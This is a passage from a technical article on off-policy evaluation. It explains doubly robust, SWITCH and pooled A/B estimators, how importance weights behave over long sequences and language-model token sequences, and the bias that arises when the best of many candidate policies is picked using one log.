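The first part needs no importance weights, because the model can make a prediction for every action in every logged context. The second part is the model's average error under the target policy, which the analyst estimates by reweighting. Together they give the doubly robust estimator, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied to logged decisions of this kind:

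$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

Suppose a crude model predicts a 62% success rate for every request in the running example, so it estimates the target policy's value as 0.62. The logged success rate is 2 percentage points lower than predicted for A and 18 points higher for B. The target policy picks each half the time, so the correction is 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.08, and the corrected estimate is 0.70. When the propensities are right, the correction cancels the model's error in expectation, so a poor model doesn't bias the estimate.

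If the log records a propensity $q(a\mid x)$ when the true one is $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\left(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}\right)\big(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big).$$

The bias is zero if either the propensities or the predictions are perfect, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. Dudík and colleagues stress that in practice neither is perfect, but because the two errors multiply, the bias is small when both errors are small. Suppose the log records propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 when the true ones are 0.9 and 0.1. Plain reweighting then gives about 0.54, the crude model 0.62 and the doubly robust estimator 0.65.

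The model also reduces the variance. In the three-part variance formula, it changes the part due to the choice of action from $\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_a[w\,r]$ to $\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_a[w\,(r-\hat r)]$. In the running example, this part is 1.21 without a model and zero with a perfect one. Outcome noise contributes 0.467 either way, so with 1,000 records the standard error can't fall below $\sqrt{0.467/1000}=0.0216$.

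| Outcome model | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None (plain reweighting) | 0.041 |
| Predicts 62% for every request | 0.0233 |
| Perfect | 0.0216 |
| Predicts that A always succeeds and B never does | 0.0455 |

The last model makes the estimate noisier than having no model at all, although the estimate is still unbiased.

A model that always predicts the same number is equivalent to the constant baseline Jeunen and Gupta recommend. In this example, the best constant does as well as a perfect model because one number is enough to balance two actions when all requests are alike. Models that use context help more when context predicts the outcomes of the heavily weighted records. Suppose B succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 15% of hard ones, half of the requests are easy, and the target policy always picks B. The standard error is 0.072 with plain reweighting, 0.050 with the best constant and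 0.032 with a perfect model.

The analyst must fit the model on different records from those used in the evaluation. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorize the logged outcomes, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would depend only on the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues split the log in half, fit a model on each half, use each model to evaluate the other half, and average the two results. A target policy learned from data must also be evaluated on separate records. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the policy and the model can be fitted on the same dataset if the evaluation uses another.

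Once the model is fixed, each record contributes an independent term, and the normal interval applies as before. Guaranteed intervals are harder to use. A doubly robust term can be negative, so before computing Gaffke's lower limit the analyst must know the maximum weight and add a constant that large to each term. Dudík and colleagues derive a bound that holds at every sample size but expect it to be too loose for most uses. With a perfect model in the running example, its margin is 0.12 on each side, compared with 0.042 for the normal interval.

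The normal interval fails here for the same reason it does with plain reweighting. If the router picks B once in 10,000 requests and the log contains no B record, nothing corrects the model's prediction for B. The estimate is about 0.30 plus half of the model's predicted success rate for B, and the interval around it is still only about 0.03 wide.

### Using the model alone where weights are large

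Even a perfect model leaves the outcome noise, which large weights magnify. Wang and colleagues' SWITCH estimator avoids this by reweighting only where the weight is at most a threshold $\tau$ and relying on the model elsewhere:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SWITCH}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[w_iy_i\,\mathbf 1\{w_i\le\tau\}+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)\,\mathbf 1\{w(x_i,a)>\tau\}\right].$$

With $\tau=0$ this is the direct method, and with a very large $\tau$ it is plain reweighting. Bottou and colleagues' clipping is the special case in which the model predicts zero for every action. A variant called SWITCH-DR replaces plain reweighting below the threshold with the doubly robust estimator.

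Suppose again that the router picks B once in 10,000 requests, so that each B record has a weight of 5,000, and that the model predicts a 70% success rate for B when the truth is 80%. With a threshold of 100, the estimate is about 0.65 and its typical error is 0.05, compared with a standard error of 1.4 for plain reweighting. But the estimate is this accurate only because the model is nearly right about B. An interval that makes no assumption about the model must still allow for any success rate for B between 0 and 1, so it is as wide as the one from clipping.

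Wang and colleagues choose $\tau$ by minimizing the estimated variance plus the square of the largest possible bias. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this bias is the probability that the target policy picks an action above the threshold. The rule is cautious because it allows for the model being completely wrong. However, it estimates the variance from the log, so it can fail when important records are missing. In a log with one successful B record, the estimated variance of plain reweighting is about 25 and the largest squared bias is only 0.25, so the rule switches to the model. In a log with no B record, plain reweighting appears to have almost no variance, so the rule keeps it and returns 0.30. Calculating the expected variance from the two policies would avoid this mistake.

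In Wang and colleagues' 2017 tests on ten classification datasets, SWITCH-DR was the most accurate method overall, and its advantage grew when they added noise to the outcomes. Saito and Joachims later found that SWITCH-DR also lost much of its accuracy when there were very many actions.

### Estimating a difference directly

A company choosing between two policies needs to know the difference between their values more than either value alone. Many things that affect outcomes, such as the time of day, affect both policies alike. Bottou and colleagues plot hourly click rates for two versions of Bing's ad engine, and the daily variation is much larger than the difference between the versions.

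They remove such shared variation with an *invariant predictor*, a prediction $\zeta(v)$ that uses only variables $v$ that the choice of policy can't affect. Let $w^+$ and $w^*$ be a record's importance weights under the two policies. The estimated difference is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\zeta(v_i)\big)\big(w^+_i-w^*_i\big).$$

Subtracting $\zeta$ introduces no bias, because both weights average 1 in every context, so their difference averages zero. How much the subtraction helps depends on how well the shared variables predict individual outcomes. If users click on 8% of pages by day and 4% at night, and half the pages are shown at each time, the time of day explains less than 1% of the variance between pages. If a model satisfies 90% of users with easy requests and 40% with hard ones, and the two are equally common, difficulty explains 27% of the variance between users.

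The running example shows why an analyst should estimate the difference between the two policies' values directly. The plain 95% interval for the target policy extends down to 0.62, the logging policy's value. With the best constant (0.78) as the predictor, the direct estimate of the difference is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.017. Its 95% interval is about 0.05 to 0.11, clearly above zero.

### A/B tests of similar policies

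An ordinary A/B test of these two policies, with 500 requests in each group, would have a standard error of 0.030. It is less precise than the estimate from the log because the difference between the group averages doesn't account for where the router sent each request. Both policies send many requests to A, and the outcomes of those requests add noise to both averages.

*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) gives the example of testing a policy against itself. The true difference is known in advance to be zero, yet the ordinary estimate is as noisy as in any other test.

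Jeunen published a remedy in July 2026. If a share $p$ of the traffic goes to policy $\pi$ and the rest to $\pi'$, the test as a whole behaves like a single logging policy, $\pi_0=p\pi+(1-p)\pi'$. The analyst pools both groups and averages $w_\Delta\,(y-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant baseline and

$$w_\Delta(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

An action that both policies choose with the same probability gets a weight of zero, so two identical policies give an estimate of exactly zero. The method also works for deterministic policies, because the assignment to groups is random. In that case, the analyst drops every request on which both policies would have chosen the same action.

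With $n$ requests in total, the variance is

$$\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x))^2}{p\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi'(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\beta)^2\mid x,a\big]-\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi')\big)^2\right).$$

For the running example's policies, splitting 1,000 requests evenly and using the best baseline (0.74) gives a standard error of 0.012, compared with 0.030 for the ordinary method. The company would need about a sixth of the traffic for the same precision.

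Jeunen proves that the new method never has a larger variance than the ordinary one. Compared with weights that depend only on group membership, it lowers the expected squared weight of an action by

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi'(a\mid x)}{p(1-p)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)^2},$$

which is positive whenever both policies might take that action. The proof turns this into an exact gap between the variances by giving both methods the same baseline. That slightly overstates the gain, because the best baseline for the new method isn't the best for the old one. In the example it gives a gap of 0.777 (before dividing by $n$), when the true gap is 0.751.

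The evidence so far comes from simulations. Jeunen simulated tests with 5,000 users and between 10 and 5,000 actions. The error was lower throughout and approached zero as the policies became more alike. An even split of traffic does not always give the lowest variance. When one policy put 95% of its probability on a single action and the other spread half of its probability over 100 actions, the variance was lowest with about 81% of traffic on the second policy, 18% lower than with an even split.

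Outcome models reduce the variance further, especially if their training gives most weight to the cases where the policies disagree. In a simulation where most users behaved almost at random, such a model cut the variance by 75% compared with the best constant baseline, and by 8% compared with a model trained in the usual way. For rankings of 25 items, Jeunen weights each item by how likely users are to see it under each policy. With a separate baseline for each position, this weighting did better than the ordinary comparison however much the two rankings differed, but without a baseline it did worse when they differed greatly.

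Unlike the ordinary comparison, the new method requires knowing the policies' action probabilities. Sakhi and colleagues offer a more cautious version that reweights one group's outcomes with bounded weights, then uses the other group to correct the resulting bias. Their estimator reduces to the ordinary comparison when the policies have no actions in common, and one variant allows for errors in estimated action probabilities.

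*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) samples each action in proportion to the gap between its probabilities under the two policies, multiplied by the typical size of the outcome model's error, instead of assigning users to policies. With only two actions, as in the running example, the gain is small, and the standard error falls from 0.0118 to 0.0113. In simulations with 25 to 75 actions and a true difference of 0.005, the design matched the accuracy of a pooled analysis of an evenly split test with 39% to 51% of the traffic. Its mean squared error was 81% to 88% below that of the ordinary comparison, but with 10,000 requests it detected the difference less than 40% of the time. Gupta and Maji leave repeated visits by the same user to future work, and the test can't measure how people respond to either policy over time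 when each user receives a mixture of both policies' actions.

All these methods for A/B tests assume that the policies differ only in the actions they choose. Suppose a new ranker usually shows the same ads as the old one but takes half a second longer to load. Any effect of the delay on clicks follows a causal path that doesn't pass through the displayed ads. The ordinary comparison would detect any clicks lost to the delay, but the pooled analysis would miss most of them because it gives little or no weight to pages on which both rankers would have shown the same ads.

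## Systems that make many decisions in sequence, including language models

So far, each record has contained one decision and its outcome, but many systems act repeatedly on the same person. A coaching app, for example, replies at every turn of a conversation, and each reply affects what the user writes next. Treating the turns as separate records would violate the isolation assumption. The analyst can instead treat each whole conversation as one record, as long as conversations don't affect each other.

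The literature calls such a record a *trajectory*. It lists the contexts, actions and outcomes in order, and the sum of its outcomes is its *return*. The value of a policy is now its average return. If $x_t$ is the context at step $t$, including whatever the system remembers of earlier steps, the probability of a trajectory under policy $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi=p(x_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1,a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid x_2)\cdots$$

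The factors written $p$ describe how users react. Nobody knows them, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weight of a trajectory with $T$ steps is the product of its per-step weights:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

This product can vary enormously even when the policies are similar. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time and the target policy picks them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step has a weight of 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean squared weight is 1.04. Over $T$ steps, the mean square of the product is $1.04^T$.

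| Steps | Mean squared weight | Median weight | Largest possible weight | Approximate effective sample size of 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.66 | 38 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.13 | 83 million | 2,000 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 0.017 | 7 quadrillion | 39 |

Overlap holds comfortably at every step, but after 200 steps most trajectories count for almost nothing and the estimate depends on a few.

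### A lower limit from capped returns

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derived a lower confidence limit for this situation. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a weighted return is never negative but can be very large. They choose a cap $c$ and replace each weighted return $w_iR_i$ with $Y_i=\min(w_iR_i,\,c)$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit for the capped average is also a lower limit for the policy's value. When all weighted returns share one cap, the limit is the empirical Bernstein bound for the capped returns, with $c$ as the largest possible value. The bound's last term grows with the cap, but too low a cap removes too much of the average. To avoid choosing the cap from the same data used to compute the limit, they use one twentieth of the trajectories to predict which cap will give the highest limit,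 and compute the limit from the rest.

They tested the method on 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each from mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest observed was about 316. The best cap was around 100, and the average weighted return was 0.191.

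| Method | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein, without a cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's inequality gives a reasonable limit because it uses the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all trajectories to come from one logging policy. The capped limit also works for logs from several policies, with a separate cap for each trajectory if necessary. It remains valid when overlap fails, because missing trajectories can only lower the expected estimate.

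Gaffke's lower confidence limit is now a simpler choice for a fixed log of independent trajectories, because weighted returns meet its conditions and it needs no cap.

Thomas and colleagues also tested an advertising problem. They fitted a simulator to data from a Fortune 50 company's website. In the simulator, a policy chooses between two classes of ads 20 times for each visitor. The logging policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new policy 0.086. With 2 million logged trajectories, the 95% lower limit on the new policy's value was 0.077, just above the logging policy's value. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. The lower limit from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

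The researchers then ran the new policy in the simulator for another million trajectories and computed the limit again. Because they checked repeatedly, the 95% confidence level doesn't apply to all three limits together. The test ran entirely in the simulator, so it supports the statistical method but can't show how real visitors would respond to the new policy.

### Weighting each outcome only by earlier decisions

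A click at step 20 cannot depend on the ads shown at steps 21 to 200. *Per-decision* weighting therefore multiplies each outcome only by the weights up to that step:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^T w_{i,1:t}\;y_{i,t},\qquad w_{i,1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid x_{i,k})}{\pi_0(a_{i,k}\mid x_{i,k})}.$$

Per-decision weighting is still unbiased because the later weights it leaves out have an expected value of 1 whatever happened before. In the 60/40 example, an outcome at step 20 has a mean squared weight of 2.2, even if the trajectory has 200 steps. But if the only outcome is a rating at the end, it is the same as ordinary trajectory weighting.

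The analyst can also self-normalize, dividing the weights at each step by their average over all trajectories. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Nan Jiang and Lihong Li, describes this version as the most practical of the pure reweighting estimators. *Bootstrapping with Models*, by Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), points out that it is biased towards the logging policy's value. With a single trajectory it returns the logged result, so it estimates the logging policy's value, and it moves towards the target policy's value as the log grows. A small log can therefore make a new policy's value seem closer to the old policy's than it is.

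Jiang and Li's main contribution is a doubly robust estimator for sequences. Let $\hat Q(x_t,a_t)$ be a model's prediction of the total outcome from step $t$ onward, and let $\hat V(x_t)$ be the average of these predictions under the target policy. If $\rho_t$ is the weight of step $t$ alone, the estimator starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$D_t=\hat V(x_t)+\rho_t\big(y_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q(x_t,a_t)\big),\qquad D_{T+1}=0.$$

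The estimate for the trajectory is $D_1$. At each step, the formula corrects the model's prediction using the logged outcome and the corrected estimate from the next step.

Suppose a conversation has two turns and succeeds if the user marks it as helpful at the end. The policies are the ones in the 60/40 example. At the second turn, the model predicts success with probability 0.6 after action A and 0.8 after B. The target policy picks A 60% of the time, so $\hat V$ is 0.68. If the logged action is A and the conversation succeeds, then $D_2=0.68+1.2\times(1-0.6)=1.16$. At the first turn, the predictions are 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so $\hat V$ is 0.67. If the logged action is B, then $D_1=0.67+0.8\times(1.16-0.70)=1.04$. If the conversation had failed, $D_1$ would have been 0.08. The average of $D_1$ over many trajectories is unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

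A good model removes the variance caused by the random choice of actions, but not the variance caused by users' reactions. Jiang and Li prove that if the analyst assumes only that contexts and actions are discrete, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}\big[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(V(x_t))\big],$$

where $V(x_t)$ is the expected remaining return and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance given everything before $x_t$. Their estimator reaches this limit with a perfect model, but the squared product of weights is still there. In the 60/40 example with 200 steps, suppose the final mark is a coin flip whatever the system does. Even with a perfect model and 100,000 trajectories, the standard error is 0.08. It would be 0.0016 if the target policy itself had produced the trajectories.

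In simulations from 2016, the doubly robust estimator usually had less error than reweighting alone, but on a sailing problem, self-normalized per-decision weighting did equally well in two of four settings. A variant of the doubly robust estimator that also relies on the model's predictions of how contexts change had the least error on simulated fundraising emails, where those predictions were almost perfect. The variant is slightly biased when the predictions are wrong.

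Each trajectory contributes one independent term to the estimate, so the confidence intervals for a fixed log also apply here. Jiang and Li find guaranteed bounds too cautious in practice and use the normal approximation. But when trajectories are long, the log may be missing important ones, and the normal interval fails in that case.

### Weighting states instead of histories

The products grow because the weight accounts for every action that led to the present step. The analyst can ignore how the system reached the present state if that state is *Markov*, meaning that once the state and action are known, the earlier history does not affect what happens next.

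The average outcome per step then depends only on how often the target policy takes each action in each state. The analyst weights a logged step by

$$\tau(x,a)=\frac{d_\pi(x,a)}{d_0(x,a)},$$

where $d_\pi$ is the share of steps that the target policy would spend in state $x$ taking action $a$, and $d_0$ is the share in the log.

Suppose a user is either engaged or bored at each turn. After action A she is engaged at the next turn with probability 0.8, and after action B with probability 0.5. In the long run, she is engaged 65% of the time under the 50/50 logging policy and 68% of the time under the 60/40 target policy. An engaged turn with action A gets a weight of (0.68 × 0.6) / (0.65 × 0.5), or 1.26. The smallest weight, for a bored turn with action B, is 0.73. In long conversations, these weights do not depend on the number of turns.

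The analyst doesn't observe $d_\pi$ but can use a balance condition. The share of steps a policy spends in a state must equal the share of steps that lead into it. In the example, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The log records which states follow which actions, so the analyst can search for weights that satisfy this condition without knowing the propensities.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a confidence interval. It applies a form of empirical likelihood to logged transitions, each made up of a state, an action, an outcome and the next state. The method considers every reweighting of the transitions that stays close to the observed log, finds the policy's value under each, and reports the lowest and highest values. In large problems it can't check the balance condition for every state, so it checks the condition for a set of features. The resulting error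 in the value is at most twice the error of the features' best approximation to the target policy's expected future outcomes.

The interval has the right coverage in large samples if the features are good enough and the transitions are independent or nearly so. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but they consider it conservative and tested only the large-sample one. On two simulated problems with a limited number of states, the large-sample interval was narrower than intervals from per-decision weights, and its coverage over 200 repetitions was closer to the nominal level. Coverage was worse on a robot-arm problem that needed a neural network. Dai and colleagues judged coverage on that problem against the median of many networks' estimates, so an error shared by all the networks would not show up.

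The greatest risk is an incomplete state. If users get bored after three long replies in a row but the recorded state includes only the last reply, the state weights will be wrong. The confidence interval can still be narrow, and more data won't correct the error. Trajectory weights don't have this problem because they need only the probabilities with which the system acted.

### Adding simulated trajectories

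An analyst can also fit a model of how users or the environment respond, then run the target policy in it. Hanna and colleagues do this on many resamples of the log and compute a bootstrap interval from the results. If the model can't represent the real environment, the error persists however long the log is, and the interval doesn't account for it. Their second method corrects the model's estimates with self-normalized per-decision weights, so this error fades as the log grows. They still call bootstrap limits "semi-safe" because the limits aren't guaranteed to hold for a log of any particular size.

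Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combine simulated and real trajectories. They fit a simulator on half of the log and run the target policy in it. They then use the other half to measure the simulator's error:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\tilde R_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(w_jR_j-\bar R^{\,\mathrm{sim}}_j\big).$$

Here $\tilde R_i$ is a simulated return, $w_jR_j$ is a real weighted return, and $\bar R^{\,\mathrm{sim}}_j$ is the average simulated return from the same starting state. The final estimate averages this result with the one obtained by swapping the halves. The normal interval around the final estimate is valid in large samples even with a poor simulator, if the propensities are known and overlap holds.

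The table compares widths of 95% intervals in their main test. The hospital data concern potassium treatment, and the other three problems are simulations.

| Problem | Reweighting alone | Simulated trajectories treated as real | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | 1,930 | 55 (missed the true value) | 1,918 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| Running robot | 281.9 | 151.9 (missed) | 281.8 |
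| Hospital records | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Treating simulated data as real gave intervals that were far too narrow. The corrected method's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repetitions, but they were clearly narrower than those from reweighting only in the sepsis case, by about a quarter. The correction still uses trajectory weights, so simulation doesn't remove the main source of variance.

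Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both this interval and an ordinary bootstrap interval and using the narrower one. That reduces coverage, since a log that happens to lack important trajectories can produce a narrow interval. Coverage also depends on accurate propensities. In the inventory problem, each of 11 actions had a true propensity of about 0.091. Coverage fell to 90% when most of the recorded propensities were wrong by 0.01, and to 82% when they were wrong by 0.02.

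Their other method gives an interval for a single starting state, such as patients at one stage of a disease. It finds a range that should contain the difference between a real return and a simulated one, then adds it to the simulator's estimate. The theorem applies to the difference for one random pair of trajectories, but the policy's value depends on the average difference. If 99% of differences are zero and 1% are 1,000, the average is 10, but a range that contains 95% of the differences can contain only zero. The method had 92% to 98% coverage in the tests, but it isn't safe when rare trajectories have extreme returns.

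### A response as a sequence of tokens

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a single response is a trajectory. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its importance weight is the product of their weights. If two models are so similar that the mean squared weight of each token is only 1.01, the mean squared weight of a 500-token response is about 145. At 1.04 per token, the figure for the response is over 300 million.

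Researchers who train language models on logged responses face the same problem. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to weight each token by its own ratio instead of by the product of all the tokens' ratios. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes that this makes the training signal approximate. An approximate signal may be good enough for adjusting a model, but a value estimate made with these weights would be biased, because a token's own ratio does not account for how likely the target model was to write the text before it.

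The probabilities may also be unavailable or wrong. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal them. When they are available, the average weight is a useful check. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports average response weights that differ from 1 during training and attributes this to a mismatch between the model in training and the one that generated the responses. But a difference between the two policies wouldn't by itself change the expected average. A persistent deviation therefore suggests that the log lacks rare responses with large weights or that the recorded probabilities are not the ones the serving software used. Landesberg and Narayan's test, in which a copy of the logging policy failed to get equal weights, points to the second problem.

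Three recent studies avoid using token probabilities. Melik Ozolcer and Sang Won Bae evaluate a few high-level choices in a health-coaching app instead of its wording. A second study matches responses by meaning, and a third simulates the environment an agent works in.

| Study | Basis for the estimate in place of known weights | Confidence interval for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* | Propensities fitted to the log, assuming that the recorded context explains each choice | Bootstrap over 23 sessions, with no guarantee at that size |
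| Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE* | Similar responses have similar errors in their automatic scores | None, only proofs that the estimate converges |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* | A learned simulator responds as the real environment would | None, and the method aims only to rank policies |

### A health coach with seven users

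If two versions of a system use the same language model and differ only in a choice made before it writes, the token probabilities cancel from the importance weight. Ozolcer and Bae use this fact in a pilot with seven students, who exchanged 350 turns with the coach and rated 280 of them. At each turn, the system chose whether to use a tool, such as web search or a program that plots health data, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The weight of a turn is the product of two ratios, one for each choice.

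The policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198, so the intervals overlap. The score combines user ratings, tool success and other signals, with different weights for users with high and low health literacy. On the two separate measures, one for ratings and one for the rest, always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one. Its apparent advantage therefore depends on how the score combines the measures.

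They also estimate that always using tools would harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Their four groups average fewer than two people each, so this estimate is at most a reason to collect more data. The fitted propensities for tool use are also uncertain, with an average calibration error of 15.7 percentage points. Much smaller errors reduced coverage in Mandyam and colleagues' simulation.

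Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and explicitly do not claim to estimate a policy's long-run value. They estimate the effect of changing the choice at one turn, given the conversation that preceded it, whereas a coach that always used tools would have had different conversations.

### Matching responses by meaning

Landesberg and Narayan point out that language models differ from most systems in one helpful way. Running the target policy on old prompts is cheap, and the expensive part is getting people to judge the answers. Xiang and colleagues start from this situation. They have human judgments of an older model's responses, unjudged responses from the target model, and automatic scores for both from other language models. Their estimate is

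$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is the automatic score, $g_i$ is the human judgment, $z_i$ is an old prompt and response, and $\tilde z_j$ is one from the target model. The form is doubly robust, but the weights come from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

The method first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then weights the old responses to bring them as close as possible to the new ones. In the basic version, each new response adds an equal share of weight to the old response most similar to it. If 40 of 1,000 new responses are closest to one old response, that old response gets a weight of 0.04. In practice, the method spreads each share over several similar old responses to speed up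 the calculation.

This approach avoids products of token probabilities, but the old responses must include something similar to every kind of new response. The automatic scores must also have similar errors on similar responses. If the target model makes a new kind of subtle mistake that the embedding doesn't capture, the correction won't account for it.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 would beat a pool of opponents. The method's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.086 when every old response had the same weight and 0.088 for a doubly robust estimate with fitted ratios. But in one of four tests that used word counts instead of embeddings, the doubly robust estimate was slightly better, with an error of 0.105 against 0.114.

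They prove that the error shrinks as data accumulate, but one term in their bound is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. With ten dimensions, halving this term takes about 1,000 times as many human judgments. When $d$ is more than two, the term shrinks more slowly than a standard error, so an ordinary interval around the estimate could miss the true value most of the time, even with a long log.

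A company can get a valid interval by paying people to judge some of the target model's own responses, as Landesberg and Narayan do in their method. If it picks these responses at random, it can correct the automatic scores without importance weights. With 400 judgments and errors in the automatic scores that have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin is about 0.04. This works for single responses judged by hired graders, but it can't show how users would have continued a conversation.

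### Simulating an agent's environment

Running the target policy is the most demanding part of evaluating an agent. The agent may browse websites or change files, and its mistakes can be hard to undo. Gonuguntla's replay tests showed that old observations soon stop being relevant once the agent's actions differ from the logged ones. Trajectory weights vary too much to be useful here, spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude in Liu and colleagues' tests.

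The method learns a simulator from logged trajectories and doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities. The simulator represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. It generates the next observation with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. An adapter converts the result into a form the target agent can read, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. Another part of the model predicts the outcomes, and the estimated value is the average of their total over many simulated runs.

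The derivation contains a flaw. The simulator favours next observations that tend to lead to actions the target agent is likely to take, but in a real environment the next web page depends on what the agent has already done, not on what it will do later. Liu and colleagues introduce this adjustment by multiplying the probability of a logged trajectory by the target agent's action probabilities without dividing by the logging policy's. With the division, the adjustment would equal 1 and have no effect. However, in a single run on a shopping task, removing the adjustment made the ranking considerably less accurate, so it may be compensating for other errors in the simulator.

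The tests covered four kinds of task, including online shopping and answering questions from documents. For most of them, Liu and colleagues made five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared the estimated ranking of the versions with their ranking in live runs. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.82 over six settings, compared with −0.61 for trajectory weighting and 0.48 for its self-normalized form.

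Telling a working agent from one that acts at random is easier than choosing between two good agents, which is the usual problem before deployment. There were also only five versions, and in one setting the 95% interval for the rank correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Without a bound on the error in its value estimates, the simulator can't establish that a new agent is better than the current one. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to rank candidates, then doing a few live runs with those that rank highest or are hardest to separate.

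## Choosing among candidate policies with the same log

The intervals in the earlier sections assume that the analyst chose the target policy before seeing the outcomes. An engineer who compares 100 versions of a router on one log and picks the one with the highest estimate breaks that assumption, because the choice depends on the outcomes.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose that all 100 versions have a true value of 0.70, and that each estimate has the running example's standard error of 0.041, with independent errors. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.80 on average. The ordinary one-sided 95% limit for that version is then about 0.74, which is still above the true value. Each limit has only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.70, but the chance that at least one does is 99.4%, and the engineer reports the highest. Real candidates often choose the same actions, so their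 errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but the highest estimate still tends to be too high.

Using an unbiased estimator doesn't help. Let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest estimate and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true value. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, show that

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat\pi)]\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V(\hat\pi)].$$

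The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for $\pi^*$, which is right on average. The second holds because no candidate is better than $\pi^*$. The winner's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value.

In their 2024 simulations, a search tried 1,000 settings of a learning method. It trained a policy with each setting on 1,000 records and scored it on another 1,000. When the logging policy was already good, the policy with the best score looked like a substantial improvement but was worse than the logging policy. Training on separate records didn't prevent this, because the search scored every policy on the same 1,000 records. A search that concentrated on promising settings did worse here than a random one, because it found more settings whose scores were large overestimates.

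### The union bound

The simplest correction is to make each limit stricter. If each of $K$ limits fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, they all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, however the errors are related. The limit for whichever candidate the engineer picks therefore holds with at least that probability. In the empirical Bernstein bound, $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2K/\delta)$.

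The next table gives the 95% lower limit for a candidate with the running example's estimate of 0.70, from 1,000 records.

| Number of candidates | Empirical Bernstein | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

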